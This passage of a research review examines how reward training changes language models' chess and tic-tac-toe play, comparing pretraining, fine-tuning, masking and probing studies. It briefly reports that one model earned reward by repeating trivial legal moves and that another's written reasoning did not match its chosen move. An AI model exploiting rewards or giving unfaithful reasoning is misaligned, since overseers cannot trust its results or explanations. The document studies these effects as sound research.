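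Testing the first hypothesis requires changing how well a model tracks the board while keeping the rest of its chess training as similar as possible. An experimenter could fine-tune one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on FEN prediction and another on the same number of tokens from the same games, without the resulting positions. Both copies would then get the same reward training. If the first copy passed FEN prediction but both stopped at the same puzzle score, poor tracking would not explain the limit. If only the first copy scored well above 30% on the puzzles, Hwang and colleagues would have much stronger evidence for their explanation.

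## Which preparation changes the result of reward training

Hwang and colleagues blamed the plateau at 25–30% on what their models had not learned before reward training began. Several later experiments vary the pretraining or fine-tuning that comes first.

The strong version of the claim that rewards cannot supply missing rules is that no reward can teach a model the rules. The weak version is that rewarding good moves does not also teach the rules, although rewarding a model for applying them correctly might.

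### Pretraining on more games

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models from scratch to control how much each one learned. The models have 5 million to 1 billion parameters and learned to predict moves in human games from Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, for the piece, the start square, the end square and any special event such as castling or check. The 81-token vocabulary can describe moves but not board positions, so the models presumably receive each puzzle as the moves that led to it and have to track the position themselves.

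In supervised fine-tuning, the models then learned to write out several possible continuations before giving the solution. Reward training with GRPO followed, with a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 for anything else. Shen and colleagues compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training, and summarise the results in one formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\mathrm{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

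| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $R$ | Share of medium-difficulty puzzles solved in one attempt |
| $L$ | Pretraining loss, which is lower for models that predict human moves better |
| $N$, $T$ | Number of parameters and number of pretraining tokens |
| $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ | Computation spent on reward training |
| $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | A fixed reference amount, $10^{20}$ operations |

The function $f$ gives the score at the reference amount, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in computation. If $g$ were 0.05 for some model, increasing computation from $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ operations would add five percentage points to the score, and increasing it again to $10^{20}$ would add another five.

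Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after reward training. The rank correlation between loss and score had an absolute value of 0.93 at $10^{16}$ operations and 0.99 at $10^{20}$. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster; the correlation between the slope and the logarithm of $T$ was 0.84. Scores before reward training correlated less strongly with pretraining loss, so reward training did not even out the differences in preparation.

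The formula applies only while scores are still rising, so it can't predict where a model will level off. Shen and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only for the model with 20 million parameters. For that model, too, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher ceiling.

These results are good evidence that earlier training limits what reward training can achieve. They don't show that board tracking in particular is responsible, because more pretraining probably improves other chess skills too. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematics, where there is no board to track.

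The best split of compute between pretraining and reward training also changed with the total budget. In the best runs of the 20-million-parameter model, reward training's share of compute rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, starting reward training earlier did not make up for the weaker pretrained model.

### Strengthening old preferences or finding new moves

Researchers disagree about what reward training changes in a model. Yue and colleagues (2025), cited by Shen and colleagues, argue that it mainly reinforces reasoning the model already tends to produce. Their evidence resembles the *DeepSeekMath* result in the previous section. A reward-trained model does better on the first attempt, but the original model solves at least as many problems when both are given enough attempts.

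Pure sharpening raises each move's probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Squaring and rescaling gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The order never changes, so sharpening can't turn the model's third choice into its first.

Shen and colleagues tested whether one such power could explain how their models changed, and it fitted only moderately well. The models did become sharper on average, but by very different amounts in different positions. To see what else had happened, they estimated each move's probability from 128 samples of written reasoning per puzzle and sorted the changes. The main kinds were:

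| Change | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a correct move | The correct move is among the top three | It is more probable |
| Surfacing a correct move | The correct move has a probability below 5% | It is among the top three |
| Strengthening a wrong move | The correct move is outside the top three | It is still outside, and the model's favourite wrong move is more probable |

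On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the models already tended to choose. On harder ones, it raised the probability of more correct moves that the models had rarely chosen, but also of more wrong moves. The reward never directly reinforces a wrong move, so the increase in wrong moves presumably carries over from other puzzles where a similar move was right.

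This mixture helps explain why the larger models got better at solving puzzles on the first attempt but hardly any better at solving them at least once in 16 attempts. On the 16-attempt measure, Yue and colleagues' finding largely holds in chess too. But the surfaced moves contradict the idea that rewards only sharpen existing preferences.

A move with a probability below 5% can still be well above zero. In a position with 30 legal moves, a model with no preference would give each move 3.3%, so the correct move would count as nearly absent. A move with a 5% probability appears at least once in eight answers about a third of the time, which is often enough for GRPO to reinforce it. The results therefore fit the view that rewards can only reinforce moves a model sometimes produces.

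Shen and colleagues calculated the probabilities over legal moves only, so their analysis leaves out any change in how often the models tried illegal ones. It therefore doesn't show whether rewards can teach the rules.

### Fine-tuning on best moves or best lines

Hwang and colleagues' models learned almost nothing when the prompt didn't list the legal moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues got reward training to work without the list by first fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chess. Their prompt gave the position as a text diagram, along with castling rights and other details, and the model answered in UCI notation.

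The study compared two main kinds of fine-tuning data. Best-move examples give a position and the engine's preferred move, with no reasoning. Best-line examples give the next four to six ply of best play and the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. Each of the two large runs used 60 million tokens, including smaller amounts of other chess data. A third run used both sets, one after the other.

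The rewards covered four tasks: choosing a move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing all legal moves of one piece. Each arrow in the table points from the score after fine-tuning to the score after reward training.

| Measure | Original Qwen | Best moves | Best lines | Both | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen move is legal | 8% | 55% → 98% | 52% → 93% | 54% → 98% | 94% |
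| Average rank of legal choices (0 worst, 1 best) | 0.56 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Best of five moves | 19% | 29% → 60% | 28% → 57% | 31% → 62% | 57% |
| Overlap with the true list of legal moves | 0.26 | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.47 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Questions about the board (not rewarded) | 31.6% | 39.5% → 71.1% | 60.9% → 64.7% | 59.3% → 82.3% | 99.5% |
| Checkmates in unusual positions (not rewarded) | 0.0% | 7.0% → 5.3% | 8.3% → 8.5% | 10.7% → 14.8% | 78.3% |

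Fine-tuning probably helped by making legal answers common enough to compare. If 8% of answers are legal, a group of eight answers contains no legal move about 51% of the time. If 55% are legal, this happens about 0.2% of the time. But Dionisopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned every model before reward training, so their experiments don't test how much rewards alone would have improved the original Qwen.

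The rise in overlap scores is evidence against the strong version of the claim. Training with a reward that measured knowledge of the rules improved that knowledge considerably, although the models had already learned part of it from fine-tuning.

The unrewarded board questions include whether a king is in check and how many moves a piece has. The gain from 39.5% to 71.1% may overstate what the best-move model learned. In a smaller run with similar data, the model scored zero on two kinds of question because it didn't follow the instructions. The same problem could have lowered the 39.5%. The model trained on both sets started from 59.3% and gained 23 points, so its improvement is better evidence that practice with moves and legal-move lists carried over to other questions about the board.

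The improvement carried over much less to the checkmate problems from Mészáros and colleagues, which use strange combinations of pieces. The best of the three models solved 14.8% of them, compared with 78.3% for the open model gpt-oss-120b, even though it chose better moves than gpt-oss-120b in ordinary positions. Average rank and checkmates measure different abilities, but gpt-oss-120b was also far ahead on the plain board questions. A model can therefore choose better moves on average while tracking the board less accurately.

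### More legal moves without better knowledge of the rules

A smaller run comes closer to testing the weak version of the claim, because its reward covered only the choice of a move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen on 15 million tokens, including answers by Llama 4 Maverick to the same task. They then compared the model before and after reward training:

| Measure | Before rewards | After rewards |
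|---|---|---|
| Chosen move is legal | 34% | 82% |
| Chosen move is trivial | 4% | 55% |
| Average rank of legal choices | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Overlap with the true list of legal moves | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Trivial moves are pawn moves on the edge of the board, or back-and-forth moves by a king or rook. They are often legal, so a model can earn a reasonable reward by playing them again and again. This model made far more legal moves but became worse at listing the legal ones. Judging by the share of legal moves alone, one would have concluded that the model had learned the rules from the rewards.

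The result supports the weak version, but it's only one run. In a similar run that used all four tasks in both fine-tuning and reward training, overlap improved from 0.37 to 0.44. Since the two runs differed in both stages, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the rewards.

### False moves and unfaithful reasoning

Reward training also changed what the models wrote before answering. Dionisopoulos and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick to collect every move mentioned in the reasoning, then checked with a chess program whether each was legal. The share of illegal moves fell in all three large runs:

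| Fine-tuning data | Illegal moves mentioned, before rewards | After rewards | Reasoning quality, before rewards | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 52% | 17% | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Best lines | 52% | 12% | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Both | 53% | 10% | 5.1 | 4.8 |

No reward depended on the accuracy of these statements. The check can wrongly count a sensible later move as an illegal move in the current position, but Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that this was rare.

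Another language model assigns the quality score, which is out of 10 and averages how effective, how efficient, and how faithful to the chosen move the reasoning is. The fall from 5.0 to 2.2 therefore doesn't measure faithfulness alone, but Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that faithfulness also fell in the best-move model and largely held up in the others. In one example, the best-move model's reasoning was about moving its king to f2 and activating its rooks, but its answer was the pawn move `b2b3`.

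The unfaithful model still chose slightly better moves than the best-line model. Best-move training teaches a model to name a move at once, so the unfaithful model may have chosen its move internally and then written reasoning to fit it. Best-line examples train a model to write out how the game continues, which could give the written moves more influence on the answer. But they don't guarantee faithful reasoning, and in a smaller run with best-line data, the quality score fell from 4.2 to 2.4.

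### Teaching board facts and rules first

If missing knowledge of the board causes the plateau, teaching that knowledge directly should make later reward training more effective. Dionisopoulos and colleagues tried this in one of their smaller runs, using questions about checks, captures and legal moves, with answers from a chess program. The table compares this preparation with others of 15 million tokens. All of these models then went through reward training on the same four tasks.

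| Main fine-tuning data | Board questions, before rewards | Legal choices, after rewards | Average rank, after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board facts | 59.8% | 72% | 0.54 |
| Answers by Llama 4 Maverick | 40.6% | 73% | 0.60 |
| Best lines | 40.2% | 85% | 0.63 |
| Best moves | 36.5% | 93% | 0.71 |

The model that answered the most board questions correctly before reward training chose the worst moves afterward. This is evidence against the idea that knowing more about the board is enough for reward training to work. But the questions covered separate facts about a fixed position, and a model can answer many of them without being able to work out how a move changes the board.

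Kim and colleagues taught models about moves as well as positions. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 100,000 positions labelled with the best move. Another copy also received 200,000 examples of two other tasks, predicting the board after a move and finding a legal move. The legal-move examples included extra positions with pins, checks, promotions and en passant captures. The table shows how often the models found the best move.

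| Model | FEN, best moves only | FEN, with added tasks | Diagram, best moves only | Diagram, with added tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1% | 19.2% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.9% | 22.3% | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 17.2% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 19.9% |

The added tasks helped every model in both notations, so the gain is probably real even though it is small. Tasks that involved only copying parts of the board text or counting pieces helped less. The gains also applied to near misses. With diagrams, Qwen3-8B's moves typically lowered its chance of winning by 6.4 percentage points, down from 8.0.

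Training on more best-move data helped almost as much as adding the other tasks. With 300,000 best-move examples and no added tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 22.2% on diagrams, compared with 22.6% for the mixed training. The margin of error on 5,000 test positions is about 1.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The added tasks still have a practical advantage, because a program that implements only the rules can produce their answers, while best moves require an engine.

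Kim and colleagues used only supervised training, so these gains are not evidence about what rewards can do. They do suggest that the models' main problem was not ignorance of the rules, because models that were taught the rules were still far from finding the best move in most positions. The two copies of each model could serve as starting points for the experiment proposed at the end of the previous section.

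### Fine-tuning on explained solutions

Training on thousands of explained solutions improved puzzle play much more. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* gave Stockfish's solutions to Gemini 3 Flash and asked it to explain each one as if it were discovering the answer. The paper fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 39,000 of these explanations, then rewarded the model for choosing the correct first move of other puzzles.

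| Puzzles | After fine-tuning | After rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 51% | 65% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 39% |
| Advanced | 30% | 39% |
| Expert | 26% | 22% |
| By theme | 46.2% | 53.6% |
| All | 40.9% | 48.1% |

The original model scored close to zero, so fine-tuning added about 41 points and reward training added another seven. This fits the view that reward training mainly improves abilities a model already has. The drop on expert puzzles could be chance, since there were only 100 of them, but there is no sign of a gain. When the researchers used only the hardest puzzles for reward training, the overall gain shrank from 7.2 points to 1.1.

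These results also suggest that the thousand o3 solutions Hwang and colleagues used may have been too few to raise the plateau. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, the model reached only 20.1% with 8,000 explanations, compared with 29.7% with 16,000 and 40.9% with 39,000.

The final score of 48.1% does not show that the model got past the earlier plateau, because it counts only the first move, while Hwang and colleagues required the whole line to be correct. Their models probably found about half of the individual moves, which is a similar rate, although the puzzles were different.

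The experiment also leaves the question about rules open, because each prompt listed all the pieces and legal moves. The model could therefore learn tactics without first learning to read a FEN or work out which moves were legal.

### Making a model try different moves

The result of reward training can change even when the starting model stays the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, introduced a method called verbalised action masking, which stops a model from suggesting the same few moves over and over. They applied it to instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B that had received no chess fine-tuning. It works as follows:

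1. The prompt gives the position and a list of allowed moves, which at first contains every legal move.
2. The model gives a group of answers, and the program scores them with a chess engine.
3. If none of the answers is the best move, the program removes the moves already tried from the list and asks again.
4. The rounds end when the model chooses the best move or reaches a fixed limit. GRPO then trains on the groups from all rounds.

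Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the model almost always suggests the same three. Ordinary sampling could produce hundreds of answers without including the best move. With masking, the first round removes those three moves, and the second draws from the remaining 27.

With the same number of sampled answers, masking led to higher puzzle accuracy than ordinary GRPO for both models. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with masking did better than the 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. A separate comparison used training positions from games against an engine. In that comparison, models trained with masking also lost less per move in full games against a weak setting of Stockfish.

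This narrows Hwang and colleagues' explanation for their plateau. Two copies of the same model start reward training with the same limited chess knowledge, so a difference between them must come from the training method. Some of the apparent lack of knowledge may be a failure to try enough moves.

Masking depends on a program that lists the legal moves, so the model never has to work them out. Masking therefore doesn't show that a better method could replace knowledge of the rules. Zhang and colleagues also score only the choice of one move, so their results don't show whether masking would raise the 25–30% for whole puzzles.

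### Rewards and strategy in tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable boards, so a simple program can find all the best moves for every position. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* used GRPO to train three small language models on this game, with rewards for a legal move, the best move and the correct format. It also tried a two-stage version, which first rewarded only legal moves and then best moves. The table shows how often each model found a best move.

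| Model | Before rewards | Best-move rewards only | Legal-move rewards first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.0% | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.4% | 34.6% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.0% | 10.4% | 27.3% |

Training on legal moves first helped all three models, especially Llama. This suggests that practice with the rules can prepare a model to learn good moves, and that reward training can provide this practice. But the two-stage models also received more training in total, which could account for some of the gain.

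Random legal moves are often good enough in tic-tac-toe, which makes the rise from 8.0% to 71.6% less impressive. In positions with at least five legal moves, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B found a best move 63.6% of the time, while choosing legal moves at random would do so 39.2% of the time. With one or two legal moves, the model found a best move 83.1% of the time, compared with 76.0% for random choice. Much of the improvement probably came from making legal moves and recognising finished games.

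Rewards for legal moves raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's share of legal moves from 11.7% to 100%, although the model had no fine-tuning on the game. This may not contradict the strong version of the claim, because the model may have known the rule already and learned mainly how to express its answer. The main rule is only to choose an empty square, and the prompt described each square in words, but the answers had to follow an unusual code, with the numbers 1–9 for X's moves and 10–18 for O's. When the model received a text diagram instead of a description, only 65.6% of its moves were legal.

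The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations from before and after reward training and scored them by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. At a middle layer, probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had gone scored 1.000 both before and after. Probes for the strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a threat that the player must block, scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after. A nonlinear probe scored slightly higher, at 0.75 before and 0.73 after.

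The model therefore became much better at choosing moves without encoding the strategic situation more clearly. The arrangement of the activations in the middle layers did change, with the stage of the game becoming more prominent and the side to move less so. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* concludes that the rewards taught the model to use information in the prompt more effectively and did not add new concepts.

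This supports the view that rewards amplify what a model already has, but only for the concepts that the researchers tested. Their probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would have missed any threats it worked out while writing. Some of its answers contain plans such as blocking a win, although those answers often describe the board incorrectly.

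Finally, the researchers showed the models boards that no legal game can reach. Probes could separate these from ordinary boards perfectly at every layer, yet the models chose moves on them as usual. This is a clear example of a model encoding something that does not affect its play. It is only weak evidence that the models failed to learn the rules, because they were never rewarded for reporting an impossible board. The probes may also have relied partly on differences in the number of Xs and Os.
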